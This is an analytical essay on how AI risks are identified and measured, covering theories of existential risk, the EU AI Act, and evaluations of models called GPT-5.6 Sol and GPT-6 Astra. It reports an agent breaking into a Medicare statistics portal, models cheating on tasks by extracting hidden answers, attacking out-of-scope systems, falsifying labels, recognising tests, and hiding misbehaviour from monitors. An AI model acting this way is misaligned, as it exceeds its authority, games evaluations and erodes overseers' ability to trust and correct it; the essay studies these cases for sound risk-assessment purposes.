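These visions lead to different hazard lists. MIRI's would start with a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours, and DAIR's with systems that are already harming people. Andreessen's would include regulation, so he would count a law that halts AI development as a hazard, while MIRI would count it as a safeguard.

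Oldenburg and Papyshev call their small study a snapshot. They picked the groups because each assesses risk differently, so the selection itself produced some of the contrast. They also conclude that all three texts are deterministic, since each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That seems too strong, because a doctor who says an infection will kill a patient unless someone treats it isn't a determinist.

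Different lists of hazards don't always contradict each other. An AI system can discriminate against people today, as DAIR warns, and a later one can escape human control, as MIRI warns. But MIRI and Andreessen do disagree. MIRI predicts that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks more technology can solve any material problem. At least one of them is wrong, and we can't tell which by reading their manifestos, because a group's vision can explain why its members look for a hazard but can't establish whether the hazard exists.

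Governments can turn such choices into rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI triggered regulation for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that this equates scale with danger and neglects what happens when people use a system. The exact number is a convention, since a model just below it isn't much safer than one just above. But evidence can help answer whether models trained with more computation are generally more dangerous.

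### Whose catastrophe it is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that this definition reflects the values of a particular group. It calls the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identifies three beliefs behind it. Transhumanists think it is good to explore ways of living beyond the human. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, which can mean creating many more happy beings. Strong longtermists think effects on the far future can outweigh effects on people alive now.

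Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress, they would have suffered an existential catastrophe under this definition, just as if a nuclear war had killed them all. A permanent halt to AI development could therefore itself be a hazard under Bostrom's definition.

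People with different values can even classify the same outcome in opposite ways. Suppose everyone gradually gives up their biological body and *Homo sapiens* disappears. For someone who cares about the survival of the species, this is extinction, but Bostrom suggests that losing any chance of such a transformation might be the catastrophe.

The philosopher Toby Ord tries to avoid choosing between these values. He defines an existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and proposes that people first make the world safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what it includes. They add that a vague definition can hide a researcher's values, whereas Bostrom's definition at least makes them easy to see.

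Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people hold these values. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They accept that a rare view may be correct, but they object to a small group defining the dangers facing everyone.

This argument shows that values determine which outcomes count as catastrophes, but not that they determine what could cause those outcomes. Even a transhumanist could be wrong about whether a particular treaty would end technological progress. Cremer and Kemp rely on this distinction when they propose that researchers study the causes of extinction and global catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They expect far more people to agree that extinction is bad than to agree on what humanity's potential is.

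The separation would prevent some confusion. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although his term also covers permanent collapse and dystopia. But values would still influence the hazard list, since researchers study extinction partly because they think it would be terrible. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always depend partly on values.

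### One disaster or many small ones

People who agree on which outcome to prevent may still look for different hazards. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

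Bostrom's paperclip example illustrates the decisive hypothesis. People give a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system stops them from switching it off, because being switched off would reduce the number of paperclips it makes, and it takes the resources they need to live. The example relies on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. An assessor worried about such a catastrophe would examine the most capable systems one at a time, looking for unintended goals and ways the system could resist control.

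Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. An assessor would have to study how disturbances spread between the economy, politics and the military, because someone who examined one AI system at a time could miss the danger.

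Suppose a country's institutions fail when disruption exceeds 100 units, and five AI-related problems cause 15 units each. An assessor who considers each problem separately would approve all five, because each leaves 85 units to spare. But together they cause 75 units of disruption, so a banking crisis that adds 30 more, which the country could otherwise have survived, would bring the total to 105 and cause a collapse. Beck objected to testing foods separately for the same reason.

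Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative hypothesis can reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about social harms. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own. If small harms can add up to a collapse, some of the harms that concern her could also be existential hazards. (Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is a separate dispute.)

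The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how a collapse might happen, not that one is likely. Kasirzadeh also doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie. Without knowing this, an assessor can't tell which small harms bring a society close to collapse, and could count almost any social problem as an AI hazard. The paperclip example is also a thought experiment, but it at least suggests what to test in a particular system.

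Choosing between the hypotheses differs from choosing between Bostrom's values and someone else's, because whether societies absorb shocks or amplify them doesn't depend on which hypothesis an assessor prefers. Both hypotheses could be true, and an assessor who considers only one will leave hazards off the list.

### The Medicare breach

A case in Australia supports the view that people can discover AI hazards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal that Services Australia, a government agency, runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

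OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated data rather than individual medical records, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed any patient's records.

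| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the server |

Some reports give dates that differ by a day. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States, and OpenAI's discovery to 11 August.

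For almost two months, nobody seems to have known that the agent had opened the files. The government's systems hadn't detected it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why. As with asbestos, the hazard existed before anyone recognised it.

But OpenAI discovered it because the company had decided what to search for. Its security team reviewed billions of test and training runs, and TechRadar reports that the team was investigating "misaligned model activity". In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models during tests and gets an alert if they use the internet in unexpected ways. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within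 48 hours.

At the same hearing, Dave Orr of Anthropic, a rival AI company, said his company had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. The result is reassuring only if the search would have detected a similar case.

People also had to decide what they had discovered. OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability", by which security engineers mean a software flaw that an attacker can use. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the prime minister's media release, which blamed "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" government websites. The choice of description affects who has to act. If the hazard is the flaw, Services Australia has to repair a server, and if it is the agent, OpenAI has to control it. Both descriptions are accurate, because the breach needed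 both the flaw and an agent that would use it.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the case. Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows AI incidents, says the review's findings had not been published. One recommendation was to consider requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents by a fixed deadline. Infobae notes that the announcement didn't define when a model counts as out of control, so someone still has to decide where to set the threshold.

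Companies can report only what they find, and a duty to report could discourage them from looking. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that Australia also plans to create a regulator that evaluates AI models itself. Its evaluations would make the list of known hazards depend less on what companies choose to look for.

### Harms that depend on institutions

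A hazard can be real even if it depends partly on a social rule. In the Medicare breach, the agent opened files that it had no permission to open. A server can send a private file in the same way as a public one, so nobody could identify the breach by examining the electrical signals alone. They would also need to know the rule about who may read the file.

Discrimination is an even clearer example. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) includes it among the risks of current AI systems and notes that a biased system in a court can lead to unjust imprisonment. Confinement is physical, but whether it is unjust depends on laws, courts and standards of fairness.

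Suppose a city uses an AI system to allocate public housing, and the system offers homes only to people in urgent need.

| | Disabled applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| In urgent need | 60 | 30 |
| Offered a home | 30 | 30 |
| Share of all applicants offered a home | 30% | 30% |
| Share of urgent cases offered a home | 50% | 100% |

The city finds no difference between disabled applicants and others when it compares all applicants, but when it compares only urgent cases, it finds that disabled applicants are half as likely to get a home. Both calculations are correct, so the city has to decide what fairness requires before it can call the system discriminatory. But 30 disabled people in urgent need are still without a home, regardless of whether or how the city compares applicants.

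This is awkward for a strict objectivist, because discrimination would not exist without shared standards of fairness. But the city's officials could all wrongly believe the system was fair by their own standard, because none of them had checked the urgent cases. For AI hazards, it is more useful to ask whether everyone assessing a system could be mistaken about it than whether the harm is physical. Discrimination and unauthorised access both count as hazards by that test, even though both depend on institutions.

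### Lines drawn by law

Legislators can also make a system "high-risk" by declaring it so. The European Union's AI Act defines risk by probability and severity but doesn't require anyone to calculate these for each product. It mostly sorts systems by type and use. Zanotti and colleagues describe four tiers in the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024.

| Tier | Example | Consequence |
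|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour | Prohibition |
| High risk | Predictive systems in the justice system | Strict requirements, including human oversight, accuracy and security |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | Transparency requirements |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Codes of conduct only |

The Act itself doesn't use the labels "limited" and "minimal". It has a separate category, "systemic risk", for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks.

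Products that endanger people in similar ways can fall into different legal categories. Zanotti and colleagues cite Prainsack and Forgó (2024), who criticise the Act for treating systems classified as medical devices as high-risk regardless of how people use them. A smartwatch may pose similar risks but avoid the high-risk category because it counts as a lifestyle gadget. Prainsack and Forgó add that this favours companies rich enough to challenge a high-risk classification in court.

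A medical monitor and a watch might run the same software for detecting an irregular heartbeat, which misses 2% of cases in both. Legislators can put the two products in different categories without changing that rate. But the categories may change how many people the errors harm, for example if only the monitor's maker has to arrange for a doctor to check the results.

Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise the Act's tiers more generally, arguing that fixed categories assume people can identify risks in advance and that these risks stay the same wherever a system is used. They would prefer regulators to monitor systems continuously and reclassify them according to their effects. This would catch a "low-risk" system that turns out to be harmful in some setting. But fixed categories let a company find out which rules apply before it sells anything. For that reason, legislators can reasonably accept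 some badly placed lines between tiers, as long as nobody treats a system's tier as a measurement of its risk.

The law also affects how people classify the Medicare breach. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. But the lack of a report isn't evidence that no crime occurred. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised intrusion.

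### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in one system

Zanotti and colleagues think the AI Act's definition of risk isn't enough for assessing or reducing the risks of AI. They propose the analysis that disaster researchers use for floods and volcanoes, which separates hazard, exposure and vulnerability. One of their examples is a recommender system, the software that selects products, videos or posts for each user of a website. On a shopping site, the three parts might look like this:

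- The hazard is that the system steers people towards purchases that harm them. For most people this is minor, especially compared with a medical system that misses a skin cancer.
- The exposure is enormous, because the system influences everyone who uses the site.
- The vulnerability varies. Someone who struggles to control their spending could get into serious debt, while most users would lose a little money.

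Suppose the site has 50 million users, 2% of them struggle to control their spending, and the system pushes 1 in 100 of those people into serious debt each year. That is 50,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 10,000 people a year. Now suppose hospitals use a skin-cancer system on 100,000 patients, 1% of whom have cancer, and it misses 5% of the cancers. That is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 50 missed cancers. An assessor who looked only at how severe the harm from each system can be would probably leave the shopping site off the list.

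Separating the parts also shows different ways to reduce the harm. The company could reduce the hazard by stopping the system from promoting goods to people who have just made several large purchases. An age limit would reduce exposure. A spending cap that users set for themselves would reduce vulnerability. If the cap protected half of the people at risk, the number in serious debt would fall to 5,000.

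But somebody still has to decide whose losses to include. Zanotti and colleagues note that AI systems use a lot of energy, so their emissions affect people who never use them. The analysis also can't settle whether 10,000 serious debts are worse than 50 missed cancers.

The method is harder to apply to general-purpose systems, because nobody can foresee all their uses. Zanotti and colleagues suggest limiting the number of users at first and watching what happens, though they warn that some risks appear only when a system is in wide use. A small trial can miss even a simple hazard. A system that seriously harms 1 in 100,000 users would harm about 100 people among 10 million users, but a trial with 1,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including anyone it harms.

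### What each theorist would add to the list

Suppose a company is about to release a research agent like OpenAI's, and its hazard list has only one entry: "The agent may open files without permission." That entry belongs on the list under any theory of risk, but an objectivist, a constructivist and a hybrid theorist would each want to add something.

An objectivist would want the entry to be specific enough to be proved wrong, so it should state which kinds of refusal the agent tries to get around, with which tools, and on which kinds of server. They would also search the records of runs that nobody had complained about, since the Medicare breach was in such records for weeks. They would keep an "other" entry, like Kaplan and Garrick's, for hazards nobody has thought of yet.

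A constructivist would ask who wrote the list of hazards and who had no say in it. The company's engineers might think mainly of leaked data, while the staff of a public health service might worry that people will stop trusting it with their records. A constructivist would also look for hazards that the company has little reason to list, such as its own delay in reporting a problem. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Services Australia about the flaw in its server, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it in that time. An objectivist should also list the delay, because it could cause harm whether or not anyone considered it a hazard.

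A hybrid theorist would divide each entry into parts that need different kinds of support. Engineers can check, as a matter of fact, whether the agent created a file on the server. The company and the regulator can agree on conventions for whether creating a small test file counts as an "incident" and how soon the company must report it. How much a breach matters when the files contain no personal information is partly a value judgement, and the people whose services are affected should have a say in it. The company could then correct a mistake about what the agent did without reopening the argument about what to report.

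All three would still want to know how often the agent gets around a refusal. The records show only what the agent did in situations it has already faced, and it will face many others once the company releases it.

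## Measuring what AI systems are disposed to do

Objectivism suits the question of how often an AI agent gets around a refusal. A tester can start the same AI model thousands of times with the same instructions, files and tools, whereas nobody can watch an ammonia store for a thousand years to count its accidents. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Runs that start identically can therefore end differently, and a fixed model in a fixed set-up has a propensity to misbehave. If it would misbehave in 2% of such runs over the long term, that is true before anyone tests it, and testers can estimate the rate from repeated runs.

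The random numbers usually come from a deterministic program. As with the coin toss, this hardly matters, because almost any ordinary sequence gives about the same rate.

### Counting failures

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without once getting around a refusal. If it misbehaves with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The tester looks for the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

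(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an agent completes about 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, so bounding the rate at 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. If customers run the agent a million times a month, a failure rate just below 1% still means almost 10,000 failures a month.

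An upper bound on how often a model misbehaves applies only to the tasks, prompts and tools in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's new flagship model, describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Astra had to label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.015%. In the baseline version, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times that bound.

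Repeating the same few tasks doesn't help much either. Suppose the 300 runs were 10 tasks repeated 30 times each. In the extreme case where each task always turns out the same way, the tester has only ten independent results, and the bound rises to 26%. Even that bound applies to other tasks only if the ten are a random sample of the tasks the agent will face.

### Scoring the same runs in three ways

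Testers have to decide what counts as a failure before they can count failures. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR estimates this by giving the model software tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures.

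Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
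| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The way testers score cheating can by itself change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In an invented case, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards the five cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These tasks are therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first two methods and within it under the third.

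Each method has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure can understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for finding answers that wouldn't be available in real work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

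Constructivists can reasonably use this as an example, because the records of the runs don't determine how METR should score them. But the three figures measure different things. A manager who wants honest work needs to know how often Sol solves a task within the rules, while someone worried about rule-breaking needs to know the cheating rate. METR's finding about that rate was much firmer, since it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

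### Changing the set-up

Other choices change what happens in a run, as well as how testers score it. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player has to work out without instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores under two harnesses:

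- With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%.
- With the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9%.

The harness mattered more than how long Astra reasoned. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", but only 62.7% in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, had published between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%. OpenAI already knew how much the harness could matter, since its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on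 the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that effect for Sol in July.

An objectivist can easily reply that Astra with one harness and Astra with another are two different systems, each with its own propensity to solve the games, just as a 10-metre pipe and a 900-metre pipe have different chances of breaking. But someone still has to decide which system to test. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, as ARC Prize argues, but a risk assessor should usually care more about the set-up that people will use, or the best one that an attacker could build. The cap on computing matters too, since the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that raising it changes both an agent's measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

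### Two tests of staying in scope

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard task would attack systems it wasn't supposed to attack. It gave models the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted vulnerable services nearby that weren't part of the task. AISI based a different test on similar incidents. It simulated difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident, and recorded whether the model attacked software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives AISI's figures. Both organisations switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity.

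| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks a planted service outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: completes an unrequested attack on outside software, in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's test makes Astra look much the safer of the two models, and AISI's makes it look much the more dangerous.

AISI's rate also depended on the instructions. In earlier results that OpenAI published, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 60 runs are 12%, well below the later 29.2%, perhaps because AISI changed the tasks or the definition of an attack in between. The scoring is also open to question, because Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI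 called the attacks unsanctioned, and that seems right for the runs in which Astra noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The label is more debatable for runs in which Astra didn't notice this.

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach offer a way to think about such conflicts in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), which brings ideas from the social sciences into computing. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as how good a teacher is. Researchers must infer it from things they can observe, such as pupils' exam results, which also depend on the pupils' home lives. A measurement has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct and not something else.

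*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into stages. Researchers start with a broad concept, such as "staying in scope". They should define it explicitly, then build an instrument that fits the definition, before recording results for individual runs. According to the paper, AI researchers often skip the definition. Two teams can then use the same phrase for different things without noticing. OpenAI's instrument detects attacks on two planted services, while AISI's detects attacks on a simulated internet, and a model could easily attack in one test but not the other.

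Jacobs and Wallach describe several checks on validity, and the two tests do badly on some of them. One check is whether an instrument covers enough of the construct. Two planted services cover little of what "scope" means, and OpenAI warns that its zero result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. Another is whether different measures of the same construct agree, and these two tests rank the models in opposite orders. A third is whether the instrument also measures something irrelevant. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Astra may have scored 29.2% partly because it is better at hacking than Sol.

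These failures count against the general claim in OpenAI's system card that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, but not against either narrow result.

### One scale or several

Anyone who still wants a single score for staying in scope has to weight the tests. If AISI's test gets weight w and OpenAI's gets 1 − w, the two models score equally when:

29.2w + 0(1 − w) = 6.3w + 55.4(1 − w), so w ≈ 0.71

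Astra has the lower score if AISI's test gets less than 71% of the weight, and Sol does if it gets more. The weights could be factual, for instance if they represented how often each situation arises at a particular company. They could also represent how bad each kind of attack is, which is partly a value judgement.

Researchers have the same argument about intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum between two views that researchers often hold without stating them. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that science can discover and measure in any system. Pluralists think there are many capacities, tied to particular environments, that can't be ranked on a common scale.

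A well-known realist definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, has the same form as the weighted score above:

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

Here V is how well an agent π achieves its goals in an environment μ, w is that environment's weight, and Υ is the weighted sum of V over all environments. A pluralist would object to the weights. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. Whether the ant navigates better than an animal that relies on landmarks therefore depends on how much weight the desert gets. Realists reply that both animals are solving the same problem, finding a good route under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the analyst's description.

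A realist can take Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 as progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist can take the same result as skill at a certain kind of game. Their worries also differ, since realists tend to look for a superintelligent system and pluralists for separate dangers in separate settings. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism, which is that the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything if it applies to every strategy that works in its own environment.

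A pluralist about intelligence can accept that each capacity is real, so pluralism doesn't imply constructivism. Whether an ant can find its way home, for example, is an objective fact. Risk assessment often depends on these narrower capacities. A hospital needs to know whether an agent can break into its database and can ignore how intelligent the agent is overall. A single scale of intelligence is more useful for predicting which untested tasks a model will be able to do.

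### When a model recognises a test

Measuring a model's dispositions is difficult because its tasks, tools and instructions in use differ from those in testing. Models can also distinguish testing from use, and may behave differently as a result. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of these rates and its short testing time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

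Suppose the model recognised the test in half of the 300 clean runs and would have behaved well in those runs whatever it does elsewhere. Only the other 150 runs are then evidence about unobserved behaviour, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2%. If the model recognised the test in 270 runs, 30 are left and the bound is 9.5%. If it recognised the test in all of them, the runs give no upper bound.

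Testers can try to discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This is a bigger problem with Astra than with Sol. In one set of trials, researchers told models to control a feature of their written reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

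Recognition can also bias a result in the other direction. Someone who shoots people in a video game may never touch a real gun, and Astra may have attacked AISI's simulated internet because it could tell that the internet was fake. If so, 29.2% greatly overstates how often it would attack real targets. But that holds only if the model is right about what is fake. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then took out-of-scope actions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's routine evaluations in July 2026. Like the Medicare breach, this happened outside a simulation, but we can't infer from either case how often Astra would attack real targets.

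### From a test to everyday use

Even without test recognition, 29.2% would not be the proportion of Astra's users who can expect an attack. It is a rate for one unusual situation with the safeguards off. To get from there to a rate in use, an assessor would also need to know how often the situation arises and how often the safeguards fail. With invented figures of 1 in 100,000 sessions for the situation and 1 in 20 for the safeguards, the calculation is:

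0.00001 × 0.292 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00000015

That is about one attack in 7 million sessions, or 15 a month if people run 100 million sessions a month. The first figure is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on which sessions count as similar. The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards are as likely to work in a session where the model attacks as in any other, but a model good enough to complete an attack may also be good at getting past a monitor.

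OpenAI tried a more direct method. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated realistic responses from the computer. A monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063%) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a gap this large would arise by chance in well under one in a thousand comparisons.

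This is better evidence about ordinary use than either of the scope tests because real people wrote the tasks. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's employees also use the model differently from its customers, so OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use.

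### Whether the numbers measure anything real

Scoring rules, harnesses and wording all affect these numbers. To find out whether the numbers reflect anything beyond the testers' choices, researchers can check whether testers who made different choices get similar results, and whether those results predict anything new. If the numbers reflected only the testers' choices, there would be no reason to expect either.

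Three organisations agree that Sol breaks rules to get a result. METR found this in software tasks. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found Sol attempting to cheat, by AISI's own definition, in 12.6% of its cyber tests. OpenAI, using services it had planted, caught Sol cheating more than half the time. The rates differ widely, as one would expect from different tasks. All three organisations tested Sol on computer tasks with a goal to reach, so they may share a blind spot. Their agreement is therefore evidence of how Sol behaves when it is stuck on a technical problem, but little evidence of whether it would, for example, lie to a patient. Sol is not unusual in cheating, since AISI found that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it.

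The evidence on prediction is more mixed. In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest simulated company network, which it had built without planting a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. A prediction based on the like-for-like ARC-AGI-3 scores from September would have correctly ranked Astra above Sol. This is only modest support, since guessing that the newer model would do better would also have been right. AISI itself had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. As with the analysts at the ammonia store, predicting the ranking was easier than predicting the level.

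The network test also depended on choices. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so by the same reasoning as for the 300 clean runs, its success rate in that set-up is at least 78% with 95% confidence. This would count as success under any scoring rule. Evidence that a model can do something is generally firmer than evidence that it won't, because a few successes establish the ability, but a model with a clean record might still do it under the next prompt.

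Astra's general tendency to stay in scope fails the test of agreement, so for now there is little reason to think that any one number measures it. There is more reason to think that the narrower tendencies can be measured. Anyone with access to the model and AISI's simulation could repeat the runs to check whether 29.2% was right for that set-up. OpenAI can also check the prediction from its simulation of employees' tasks, because it now monitors Astra's real use of tools for misbehaviour. If serious flags among employees turn out to be about half as common as they were with Sol on similar work, the simulation measured something that exists outside it. This check only works for failures that the monitor can detect, that happen often enough to count, and that the company would still be able to count afterwards.

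## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe reports a fact

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, but researchers still assign probabilities to such events, ranging from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 10% this century. Policymakers treat these estimates as reasons to act. A 2% rate of misbehaviour in tests describes how often a fixed model would misbehave over many runs. "A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070" can't describe a frequency of this kind, because the years up to 2070 will happen only once.

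### Three ways to justify a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: counting similar cases, calculating from a theory, or relying on her own judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

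Counting works well for car insurance because insurers have records of many similar drivers, and choosing different records might change an estimate by about 20%. Counting is harder in politics. In 2015, no country had ever left the eurozone, so someone forecasting whether Greece would leave had to choose between counting failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Tonight's flight belonged to several classes with different crash rates, but all of them were classes of flights, whereas the AI comparisons are with other kinds of events. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of the AI comparisons whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

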